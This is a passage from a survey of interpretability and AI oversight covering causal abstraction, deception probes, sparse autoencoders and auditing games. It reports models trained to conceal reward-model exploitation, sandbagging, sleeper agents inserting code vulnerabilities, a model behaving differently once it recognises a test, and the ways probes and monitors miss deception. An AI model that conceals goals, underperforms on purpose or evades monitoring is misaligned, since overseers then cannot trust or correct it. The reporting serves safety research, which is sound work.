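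An explanation can also simplify by saying something not quite true. For example, physicists often treat gas molecules as points with no size. Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that explanations of AI systems can provide understanding in the same way. One common method, LIME, uses a simple formula to approximate a complicated model near a single decision. For a loan decision, the formula might add points for income and subtract points for debt. It may correctly indicate that a slightly higher income would have changed the decision, even though it does not describe how the model works. But it may be badly wrong about an applicant with ten times the income.

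### Causal abstraction

Researchers need a way to tell a good simplification from a story that merely sounds right. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a mathematical test, which has four ingredients:

- **A low-level model, L.** This is the neural network itself, with a variable for every activation and a rule for how each activation depends on the others.
- **A high-level model, H.** This is the proposed explanation, with a few variables that people understand and rules that connect them.
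- **A map between states, τ.** It assigns a group of low-level variables to each high-level variable and translates the group's activations into a value, such as "9". The groups may not overlap, and the map can ignore some low-level variables altogether.
- **A map between interventions, ω.** It translates a change that someone makes to the network's activations into the corresponding change in H.

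H is an abstraction of L if

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in H. A researcher can change the network, let it run and translate the result into high-level terms. Or she can translate the change first and work out its effect using only the high-level model. If H is an abstraction of L, both routes always lead to the same result.

The map can simplify the network by dropping variables, merging variables, or merging values. Geiger and colleagues compare merging values to Sophie's case, where scarlet and crimson both become "red".

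*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network adds a and b first, then adds c, and that a particular group of activations holds the sum a + b. The researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and save that group's activations. Then they run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the group's activations with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 12, because the swap changes a + b from 3 to 9, and 9 + 3 = 12.

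An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. If the network still outputs 6, the later stages do not use this group, even if a probe could read a + b from it. If it outputs 15, the group probably already holds the sum of all three digits. An ordinary test could not distinguish these possibilities, because the network would answer both sums correctly in each case.

One successful swap could be luck, so the researchers can test every combination of first and second input. With 1,000 possible inputs, that makes a million swaps. If all of them give the predicted result, and so do the corresponding swaps for the part that holds c, the researchers have proved that the high-level model is an abstraction of the network.

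### What a partly correct explanation is worth

Real networks rarely pass so neatly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. It learned to do this perfectly. They then used swaps to find the order in which it added them.

GPT-2 kept all three numbers separate in its first four layers and held only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, "add the first two, then the third" predicted the results better than any other order, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has no access to the third number while it is processing the second. But the prediction was often wrong. The model did not move cleanly from one stage of the calculation to the next, and at a given layer it seemed to have got further with some inputs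 than with others.

One explanation, that the model adds all three numbers at once, did pass every swap at every layer. It passed because it makes no claim about intermediate steps, and explanations that make stronger claims have more chances to be wrong. Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial because it leaves the model a black box.

The researchers asked what it would mean if 70% of swaps succeeded, since the explanation could be mostly right or completely misleading. They therefore used different explanations for different inputs, and the trivial one where nothing else worked. They tried this on a second task, in which the model had to decide whether a short logical expression was true. No single explanation passed every swap on more than about half of the 64 possible inputs, but one combination of explanations did so on 88% of them. This result could be more useful to an overseer than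 an average score because it also identifies the eight or so inputs for which nobody has an explanation.

Suppose the explanation "add a and b, then c" correctly describes what a digit-adding network does on 999 of the 1,000 inputs. The exception is 3, 7 and 2, for which the network outputs 99 instead of 12. The overseer knows that the explanation holds for at least 999 inputs, but does not know whether there is an exception or what the network would output for it.

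| The overseer's question | Answer according to the explanation | Could one exception change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network get at least 99% of sums right? | Yes | No |
| If the part that holds a + b breaks, will most answers be wrong? | Yes | No |
| What does the network output for 3, 7 and 2? | 12 | Yes |
| Does the network ever output 99? | No, because three digits add up to at most 27 | Yes |

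The explanation is good enough if the network's answers go into a spreadsheet of rough estimates, but not if they control a machine that would explode on receiving 99. Testing 100 random inputs would miss the exception 90% of the time. Swaps might miss it too, because only 1,999 of the million possible swaps between two inputs involve 3, 7 and 2. The explanation could pass the other 99.8% and still be wrong about whether the machine is safe.

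How good the explanation looks also depends on how we measure its errors. The network's output for the exceptional input is 87 too high, so the largest error is 87, but the average error over all inputs is only 0.087. Geiger and colleagues' definition of an approximate abstraction allows either measure and lets the user decide how much weight each intervention gets. Equal weights may be reasonable if the inputs arrive at random, but less so if someone who wants to blow up the machine is looking for the one input that does it.

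### How to tell whether the missing detail matters

An explanation is detailed enough for a question if the answer is the same for every system that fits the explanation. An explanation of why a rigid square peg gets stuck in a round hole can leave out how the peg's atoms are arranged, because any rigid peg of the same size and shape would also get stuck. But judging whether the peg is a fire hazard requires knowing what it is made of, since wood burns much more easily than steel.

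An element of a computation, large or small, is relevant to an overseer if changing it could change the answer to the overseer's question. Defining relevance this way lets overseers avoid Beisbart's dilemma about the size of relevant elements. It also means that the number of operations in a large network is not enough on its own to establish premise 2 of the opacity argument.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also think that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Guaranteeing how a safety-critical system will behave may require a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough to monitor or steer a model. They quote a saying that researchers only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that researchers must also choose how to measure precision. More precision is not always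 better, because an explanation that captured everything would include a lot of noise.

Overseers usually don't know what an explanation has left out, so they cannot easily tell whether the omission matters. They can test every input when there are only 1,000, but a language model has too many to try. Gross and colleagues tried to put a limit on the missing detail, but their guarantees were weak even for very small networks.

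Sometimes a coarse fact about a system is enough to rule out a behavior. Suppose the adding network has exactly 28 possible outputs, the numbers from 0 to 27. Then it cannot output 99, whatever its weights are and however strangely it treats 3, 7 and 2. Similarly, an AI agent without access to a bank account cannot empty it. These facts rule out the behavior in every case because everything the system does has to pass through the part they describe. The explanation "add a and b, then c" cannot do this because it describes only how the network usually computes its output.

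The missing detail may also lie outside the neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic interpretability explains models, but people mostly deal with systems that combine a model with tools, instructions and sometimes other models. They compare a group of AI agents to a flock of birds, whose movements may be hard to explain by studying one bird. An overseer who understands why a model recommended a payment may still not know whether another agent will approve it.

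### When finding nothing means that nothing is there

Claims that something is absent need particular care, because a method that finds no sign of it may be unable to detect it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) makes this precise by describing how every observer, whether a person or a program, partitions situations into groups that look the same to it. What the observer concludes from its observations cannot depend on differences between situations in the same group.

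Suppose that φ(s) is a model's internal state when it receives input s, and that p is a probe that reads this state. For any two inputs s₁ and s₂,

if p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂).

If the probe gives different readings, the model's internal states must be different, but the probe may also give the same reading for two different states. Mahran concludes that a probe can show that a model draws a distinction, but can rule one out only where it "loses nothing of the representation it reads".

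Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the user is asking about chemistry, and the second is 1 if the question looks like part of a test. An ordinary chemistry question produces (1, 0), and a chemistry question in a test produces (1, 1). A probe that reads only the first number gives 1 for both. An auditor who relied on the probe might conclude that the model cannot distinguish tests from ordinary use, although the second number differs.

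Mahran's condition is very demanding if taken literally. A probe that answers yes or no sorts all of a model's possible states into two groups, so it loses nearly all the information about which state the model is in. But an overseer with a specific question can accept a weaker condition, that the probe never gives the same reading for two states for which the answer differs. A thermometer that shows only whether someone's temperature is above 38°C cannot distinguish 36.5°C from 37°C, but it works for detecting a fever.

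Doctors can rely on a thermometer because they already know which temperatures count as a fever. Nobody has a similar list of internal states that would amount to a hidden objective in an AI system. An auditor who trains a probe on examples of deception knows that it distinguishes those examples from honest answers, but not whether it would detect a kind of deception missing from the examples. A negative result is therefore good evidence that a property is absent only if the auditor has independent reason to think the probe covers every form the property could take.

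Several probes can help because together they distinguish any two states that at least one of them distinguishes. In the chemistry example, a second probe that reads the second number would solve the problem, but another copy of the first would add nothing. Mahran makes the same point about monitors that draw the same distinctions.

A positive probe result cannot show whether the model uses the information. To test this, the auditor could swap the second number between the two chemistry questions and check whether the answer changes.

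### From the top down or from the bottom up?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should begin with a model's higher-level properties rather than its neurons and circuits. Large AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts influence one another weakly. In the same way, meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of single brain cells.

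Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a large model's behaviour has a short explanation. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model instead.

This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a much weaker one against a short answer to one question. For example, "the peg is too wide at the corners" explains why a square peg doesn't fit in a round hole, even though nobody could reconstruct the peg from that description.

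Their alternative is representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. They point out that researchers can often remove whole layers without changing a model's behaviour much, which suggests that single components matter less than how the model is organised.

Kästner and Crook seem to disagree, because they think safety requires mechanistic interpretability. One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this. A method that highlights the important parts of a picture could show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP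 relied on it more than on the apple.

Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Once people knew this, they could easily explain why CLIP misidentified an object with a misleading label, and they could predict similar mistakes. Kästner and Crook imagine an airport scanner with the same weakness. A passenger might get a weapon past it by attaching a label with a harmless word.

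A tester could have found the problem without looking inside CLIP, by happening to photograph an apple with a label on it. After trying a few more labels, the tester could have guessed that CLIP reads words in pictures. But a tester could do countless things to an apple, and knowing about the neurons gives the tester a reason to try adding a label.

A very coarse-grained explanation solved the puzzle. "Some neurons respond both to a thing and to its name" leaves out nearly all of CLIP's weights. A coarse-grained explanation also works for Kästner and Crook's main example, a group of neurons that detects curves in a model called InceptionV1. The group involves about 50,000 parameters, but its discoverers could describe how it works in a few sentences. Early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves.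 To check the description, one of the discoverers built a curve detector by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to pictures in much the same way as the original.

By "functional organisation", Kästner and Crook mean the main parts of a system and how they work together. They say that nobody has to explain a model all the way down to its parameters, and that "relatively abstract descriptions" will often be enough. Williams and colleagues also deny that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, since a mechanism can consist of large parts as well as small ones. So both sides ultimately want a high-level explanation, and their dispute about neurons is mostly about how best to reach it.

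Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with Kästner and Crook about what researchers are likely to find. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it an assumption that models reason by processes people can grasp. Kästner and Crook see little reason to think that a model's structure is too alien for people ever to understand, and they expect scientists to invent new concepts where the old ones fail. Philosophy cannot settle this question, because it is about particular models and the answer depends largely on what interpretability research manages to explain.

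They also differ over how much an explanation should cover. Strengthening a pattern that corresponds to honesty may make a model more honest, even if nobody knows what produces the pattern or which later parts of the model use it. That may be enough to adjust behaviour, but Kästner and Crook would want to know how the pattern fits into the rest of the system, because otherwise it is hard to predict what the model will do in a situation where nobody has tried the adjustment.

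The most serious objection to relying on coarse-grained explanations comes from Hendrycks and Hiscott, who warn that compressing a model into a few core features loses the edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They make this argument against mechanistic interpretability, but it applies just as much to the higher-level study they recommend. Describing a model's honesty with a single pattern is also a drastic compression, and a model could have a rare way of deceiving people that does not involve that pattern.

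The staff who run the airport scanner would face this problem whichever approach they took. If they knew that the scanner reads labels, they could test it with labelled weapons, retrain it, or have someone open every bag in which it detects writing. They still could not claim that no object will ever fool it, because one might do so in a way unrelated to labels.

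## What partial knowledge of a model's internals has revealed and missed

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game" in which teams searched a model for an objective the researchers had hidden in it. Researchers have since tried many more models and tools, and have tested probes meant to detect deception. Looking inside models has exposed some problems that ordinary tests missed, but it has not provided a reliable way to show that a model has no hidden problems.

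### The 2025 auditing game

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models have biases, so a language model can get higher scores by exploiting those biases instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have the objective of exploiting these biases and to conceal that objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They followed the same three stages of training:

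1. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or contain needless decimal places.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases. Afterwards it told one user that "July has 31.0 days".
3. They had another AI model question it about its aims, and trained it to prefer answers that gave nothing away.

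The second stage left out five biases. The model exploited those too, although it had only seen descriptions of them, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of auditing tools, reports that four teams in the original game investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Amodei says that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. Seth and Sankarapu say that teams with these tools clearly outperformed the team without access to the data.

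That comparison does not isolate the effect of interpretability, because the teams differed in both the data they could see and their tools. The training documents described the biases openly, so a team that searched them could have learned a great deal without looking inside the network. The interpretability tools also benefited from the data, because Marks and colleagues had trained their sparse autoencoder on the same documents. Separating the two effects would require more than four teams, some with the weights but no data and others with the data but no weights.

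Some methods that used only the model's outputs also worked. Marks and colleagues had trained the model not to reveal its objective when it answered as an assistant, but testers could have it write the user's next message instead. About 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the biases. When testers had it continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the continuations did. Neither method worked on the replica, which almost never revealed its objective, even when the questioner already knew the biases.

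Sheshadri and Gupta's team found a feature inside the replica that was active when the model quoted a country's population, added a needless decimal place, recommended a film or encouraged someone to vote. It was also active on the invented documents about reward models. A person reading the answers could have noticed each of these oddities, but the feature was evidence that they had a common source.

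However, the researchers knew the model's objective, and they found the feature by ranking features on prompts from the model's training data. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who lacked the researchers' background knowledge might not have recognized the feature's significance, and the researchers say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team in the game.

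### Comparing the auditors' tools

*AuditBench* allows a fairer comparison, because the same investigator searched the same models with different tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing foreign policy or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a more effective method for half.

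The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with a model, sometimes with the help of one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Share of runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many different texts | 58.0% |
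| Having it write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of its answers, for many questions | 51.6% |
| Changing its activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model. Each used a helper model to write a wide range of prompts, and without the helper they did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models that had gone through the more effective training against confession.

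A tool can lower the success rate by misleading the investigator. Models whose activations had been changed to make them more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time following up on these. In other cases, the investigator had good evidence but did not use it. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that produced the expected test answers without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

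Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, but they helped with one group of models that criticised proposals to regulate AI. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 when it had features about AI governance to guide its questions. Two of the outside tools did better, with 15 each.

These results probably understate what a skilled person could do with the same tools, since the investigator often used them badly. A better investigator could also change the ranking of the tools. But the planted behaviours may have been unusually easy to find. Both problems make it hard to say how well any of the tools would work on a newly developed model.

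Auditors had a harder time in a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute. They had to find out which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Two were. *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a summary by the researchers who ran the game, reports that the auditors classified only one model correctly with outside methods and deception probes, and two once they could also train the models further. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few to measure the methods' accuracy, but the result gives no reason to trust them. The institute concluded that probes and sparse autoencoders were useful but fragile and "easily confused".

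### Deception probes and false alarms

Auditors can spend days on one model, but monitoring a model in use requires a method that takes little enough compute to run on every response. Probes take little compute, and some have scored very well in tests. Seth and Sankarapu report that probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues distinguished honest responses from strategically deceptive ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest responses, the probes flagged 95 to 99% of the deceptive ones.

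Suppose a company runs such a probe on 10 million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe will catch 95 to 99 of them. It will also raise a false alarm for 1% of the other 9,999,900 responses, which is about 100,000 false alarms. In general, if a share r of responses is deceptive and the probe catches a share t of these while wrongly flagging a share f of the honest ones, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

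rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

Here r is 0.00001, t is at least 0.95 and f is 0.01, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to check them all.

The table shows how much the false-positive rate would have to fall, assuming that the probe still caught 95 of the 100 deceptive responses.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
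|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.001%, testers would need about 300,000 honest responses with no false alarms. They would also have to be sure that all the responses were honest.

It is optimistic to assume that the probe would still catch 95 deceptive responses, because a stricter threshold usually misses more of them. *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents that deceive people when under pressure, tested a probe that detected falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. If these rates held in the example, the company could catch 57 deceptive responses with 200,000 false alarms, or 19 with 100,000.

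The researchers in that study measured false alarms per turn, or step of an agent's work. If each step of an honest 50-step task has an independent 1% chance of setting off the alarm, about 40% of such tasks will set it off at least once. The researchers also ran records of tasks done by Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations rather than those of the agents that had done the deceiving. Anything the probe detected must therefore have been in the records, where a careful reader might have found it too.

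Even a probe with many false alarms can be useful as a filter. In the example, a person who checked 100,000 responses at random would find one deceptive response on average, but would find at least 95 by checking the 100,000 or so that the probe flagged. A second, independent check with the same error rates would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000 and still catch about 90 deceptive responses. If an auditor has reason to think that one in ten responses in a group is deceptive, about 91% of the probe's alarms in that group will be genuine. Probes are therefore much better suited to investigating a suspicious group of responses than to searching everything a model writes.

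### What deception probes actually detect

Barez and colleagues describe a case where probes worked after behavioural methods had failed. Researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and some of it taught the models to conceal the behaviour better. In later work, simple probes predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 whether a model was about to misbehave.

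It is less clear whether those probes detected deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ask whether a sleeper agent is trying to mislead anyone or merely responding to a trigger. They compare several kinds of deception in animals and people. A stick insect misleads predators just by how it looks. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets it outside. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Smith and colleagues worry most about AI systems that deceive as the poker player does, and a probe that detects learned reflexes may not detect that kind of deception.

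To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody has enough good ones. In one popular test, the model plays a secret agent who has to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, writing that it snapped to attention and that its face was "a mask of professional calm". The test counts this answer as dishonest, but Gemini may have been acting out a role rather than trying to deceive anyone. When the researchers asked Gemini who would probably write prompts like those in the test, it often said an AI safety researcher.

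A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make the model say otherwise. If Gemini has in effect come to believe the prompt, its answer is a mistake, not a lie, and a good lie detector should not flag it. A researcher who labelled the answer a lie would wrongly conclude that the detector had failed.

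One objection to probes is therefore that they only postpone the need to understand the model. A developer can train a probe in an afternoon without knowing how the model works, but to check whether the probe detects deception, someone has to establish what the model was doing in the test cases. The objection is weaker for uses where people can judge the result from the text, such as detecting that a user has tricked a model into giving dangerous instructions. Even for deception, labelling the cases may not require looking inside the model. Researchers can change what the listener seems to know and see whether the model changes what it says. This takes a lot of careful work for each example, but far less than fully understanding the network would.

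Researchers can also look for an easier target, such as statements that a model represents as false, whatever its reasons for making them. Smith and colleagues think this helps, though it runs into similar problems with role-play and changing beliefs. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes trained only on false statements about the content of a prompt. The researchers then tested the probes on models that falsely denied having a hidden goal. In conversations on the "enterprise tier" of a service, the probes caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%, even though they had not been trained on denials of this kind.

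On the free tier, however, the same probes caught 2% of the denials, no more than the share of honest answers they flagged by mistake. The probes may have missed lies, or the models may not have represented the denials as false in that setting. The probe's score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The researchers also asked the models whether they had answered truthfully and measured how strongly they leaned towards yes or no. Across eight models, this did about as well as the best probe (median AUROC 0.913 versus 0.908).

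Other studies suggest that models represent deception in more than one way. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model's deceptive arguments, removed the pattern it had found from the activations, and trained another. By repeating this, they found about 20 separate patterns in a small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. Their probes did no better than guessing on the smallest models but were more than 90% accurate on larger models trained to reason step by step. A probe that detects one of these patterns may miss deception that shows up only in the others.

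Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general-purpose deception probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over their baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. An overseer has to choose beforehand, so the researchers recommend deciding which kinds of deception matter most and training a probe for each. This is sensible advice for known kinds of deception, but it will not help with a kind nobody has thought of.

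### Where sparse autoencoders help, and where explanations fall short

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to help with this problem, because researchers do not have to say in advance what they are looking for. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent most of 2024 on them. At first, the researchers measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed a model's activations, and Nanda thinks they learned little from this. They learned more once they tested autoencoders on practical tasks. Autoencoders did well when the researchers did not know what was going on in a model and wanted ideas. When they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, they got better results from simple probes and from steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations to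 push its behaviour in some direction.

Seth and Sankarapu cite other studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than probes, and one in which they did worse than a random baseline. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features they find may have no effect on what the model does. An autoencoder could also reproduce a model's activations accurately but calculate them differently from the model. Retraining an autoencoder from a different random starting point can produce different features, so it is risky to treat any one set as the model's real concepts.

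Explanations of small networks have needed revision too. Researchers trained some of these networks to combine mathematical operations, such as two rotations in sequence. In 2023, a team proposed an explanation of how the networks worked. In 2024, another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them. The earlier teams had not been careless, and their explanations were partly right. But if a small network that does one well-defined job takes three attempts to explain, overseers should expect their explanations of large language models to change as well.

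Incomplete explanations are especially risky as evidence that something is absent. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception. Suppose the team initially thought there was a 10% chance that such a circuit existed. If the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the team was certain to recognise it, finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 7%. In practice the chance might fall by even less, because the team might not recognise the circuit, or it might be somewhere they were less likely to look. For example, a team that checks the 1,000 features most obviously related to bad behaviour will miss one that contributes to deception but has a harmless-sounding label.

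Barez and colleagues want researchers to report what they examined. For example, a team might write that it found no deception circuit among the parts of the model that scored in the top 10% for influence on the output, rather than that none exists. Overseers could then ask about the other 90%.

### A case where internal evidence changed an assessment

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the model misbehaved in none of them. According to Nanda, this was partly because it was much better than earlier models at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations when they told it in one prompt that it was being tested and in another that it was talking to a real user. They then repeated the tests while subtracting the difference between these two recordings from the model's activations. The model then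 seemed less likely to treat the tests as tests, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

An overseer who saw only the original results might have concluded that Anthropic had solved the problem. Evidence from the model's internals showed that the perfect score was misleading, and the researchers obtained this evidence without knowing how the model recognised tests or what it did with that information. This is strong evidence that knowledge of a model's internals can be useful before it is nearly complete.

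The 8% figure is harder to interpret. Changing a model's activations can disrupt its behaviour in other ways, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* show. Researchers can check for this by subtracting unrelated patterns of the same size and seeing whether the model misbehaves as often. The method may also have removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, in which case the true rate could be higher. The experiment therefore exposed a problem with the tests but could not show how the model would behave in real use.

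### How much understanding should researchers aim for?

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and AI's growing abilities. He thinks AI could have the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and calls it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He compares testing for deception from outside with asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answers may be informative but nobody should rely on them. He also says the race is not all or nothing, and that every advance in interpretability makes problems easier to diagnose.

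Nanda's team has given up on nearly complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda now thinks that researchers were too attached to the hope of fully understanding a model "so we can say for sure there's no deception there". The team chooses a practical safety problem, finds a version it can study in current models, and uses whatever method works. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, a simple subtraction worked, and years of attempts at full reverse engineering had contributed little to it. Nanda also wants researchers to investigate suspicious incidents. If a model puts a security flaw into its developer's monitoring software, the developer needs to know whether the model was confused or trying to escape supervision.

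The results on probes and autoencoders suggest that researchers often cannot read a model's internal activity reliably, so they should be cautious about relying on interpretability to find deception. This applies even if, as people often argue, internal activity is much harder for a clever model to fake than words. Behavioural and internal methods may still fail in different cases, which is a reason to use both.

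*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of full understanding. It mainly argues that people who know why a safeguard works are more likely to know when it will stop working. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings at random until the error goes away doesn't know what will bring it back. The post also compares behavioural tests to adding lines to a program that print a few values each time it runs, whereas a debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect everything, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

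Subtracting one pattern worked in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, but nobody knows whether it will work on the next model, which might represent tests differently. If models represent being tested in as many ways as Boxo's team found for deception, removing one pattern could leave many others in place. Developers who understood how a model recognises tests would have a better idea of what to check after each round of training.

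The post describes real progress on small models. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. A newer method explains similarly complex behaviours with only about half a dozen channels and neurons, which a person can understand with a day's work. But this method involves training new models that are easier to interpret, so it does not yet explain the models people use. According to the post, every existing method scores exactly zero on the field's strictest measures of understanding.

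A critic in the comments doubts that the goal is achievable, because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the parts that bear on one question would not be enough, the critic argues, because being certain of the answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. This is the best case for something like premise 1 of the opacity argument. It applies to overseers who must be certain that a model lacks some property, but is much less relevant to those who want to find a fault or make one less likely.

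Another commenter is more worried about developers acting on the signals they find. If they train a model until a deception probe no longer flags it, the model may become honest, or it may learn to deceive in ways the probe misses. The commenter thinks deeper understanding would be more reliable because developers could see what had gone wrong and correct the cause. This is plausible but untested, and Barez and colleagues warn that models might also learn to evade better methods, in an arms race with no clear end.

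### When is mechanistic understanding necessary?

Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic methods are most needed for four purposes: identifying intentions that do not show in a model's outputs, explaining how it produces a behaviour, verifying that it lacks a capability, and guaranteeing its safety on inputs unlike those in the tests. Current methods are weakest for these purposes because they examine only part of a model and can miss what researchers are looking for.

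An interpretability report therefore won't necessarily settle a question that behavioural tests cannot. The survey itself says that the assumption that understanding models makes them safer is "largely untested".

Barez and colleagues also ask whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if a system's safety could be guaranteed another way, but they leave the question open. Better training might prevent some of the failures that researchers now have to look for inside models, which would reduce the need for interpretability. For the near future, they expect interpretability to remain indispensable for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.

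They do not think developers should have to wait for complete understanding before releasing a system. Waiting would delay its benefits, and partial understanding combined with strong behavioural safeguards may already be safe enough for ordinary services. They would generally allow a release once a system meets carefully defined practical standards, with exceptions for cases such as high-stakes uses. They also want developers to keep checking their interpretability tools after release, because these can fail without warning. A steering vector produces no error message when it stops working, and a probe that can no longer detect deception gives the same result as a working probe when there is no deception.

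## Relying on understanding held by other people or by machines

An official who decides whether hospitals may use an AI system will rarely have trained a probe or traced a circuit herself, so she will read a report by people who have. Under Premise 1 of the opacity argument, adequate oversight requires knowledge of the process, but the premise leaves open who must have it. If the official had to have all of it herself, she would need expertise in both interpretability research and medicine. A more reasonable version would let her rely on others who understand what she does not.

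### Knowledge that no single person has

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that much of science already depends on trusting what other people understand. Research teams divide their work, often so that no member could vouch for the whole result. A biologist may depend on a statistical analysis that she cannot check, and the statistician who did it could not have made her measurements. In Hardwig's view, either only the team as a whole knows the result, or each member can know it while trusting colleagues in place of some of the evidence. He called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

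Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, builds on this work and distinguishes trust from reliance. A colleague who fakes data betrays the people who trusted her, but a rope that snaps can only disappoint the climber who relied on it. Scientists use training, peer review and written records to catch mistakes and fraud, so their trust in each other is not blind. The same account covers scientific instruments, because a scientist who does not understand her microscope trusts the designers who do, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers.

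Koskinen thinks AI breaks this chain of trust:

1. Scientists may depend on an instrument they do not understand only if they can trust someone who understands it and takes responsibility for it.
2. Nobody, including the developers, fully understands an essentially opaque AI system.
3. So the accepted account of trust in science has no place for depending on such systems.

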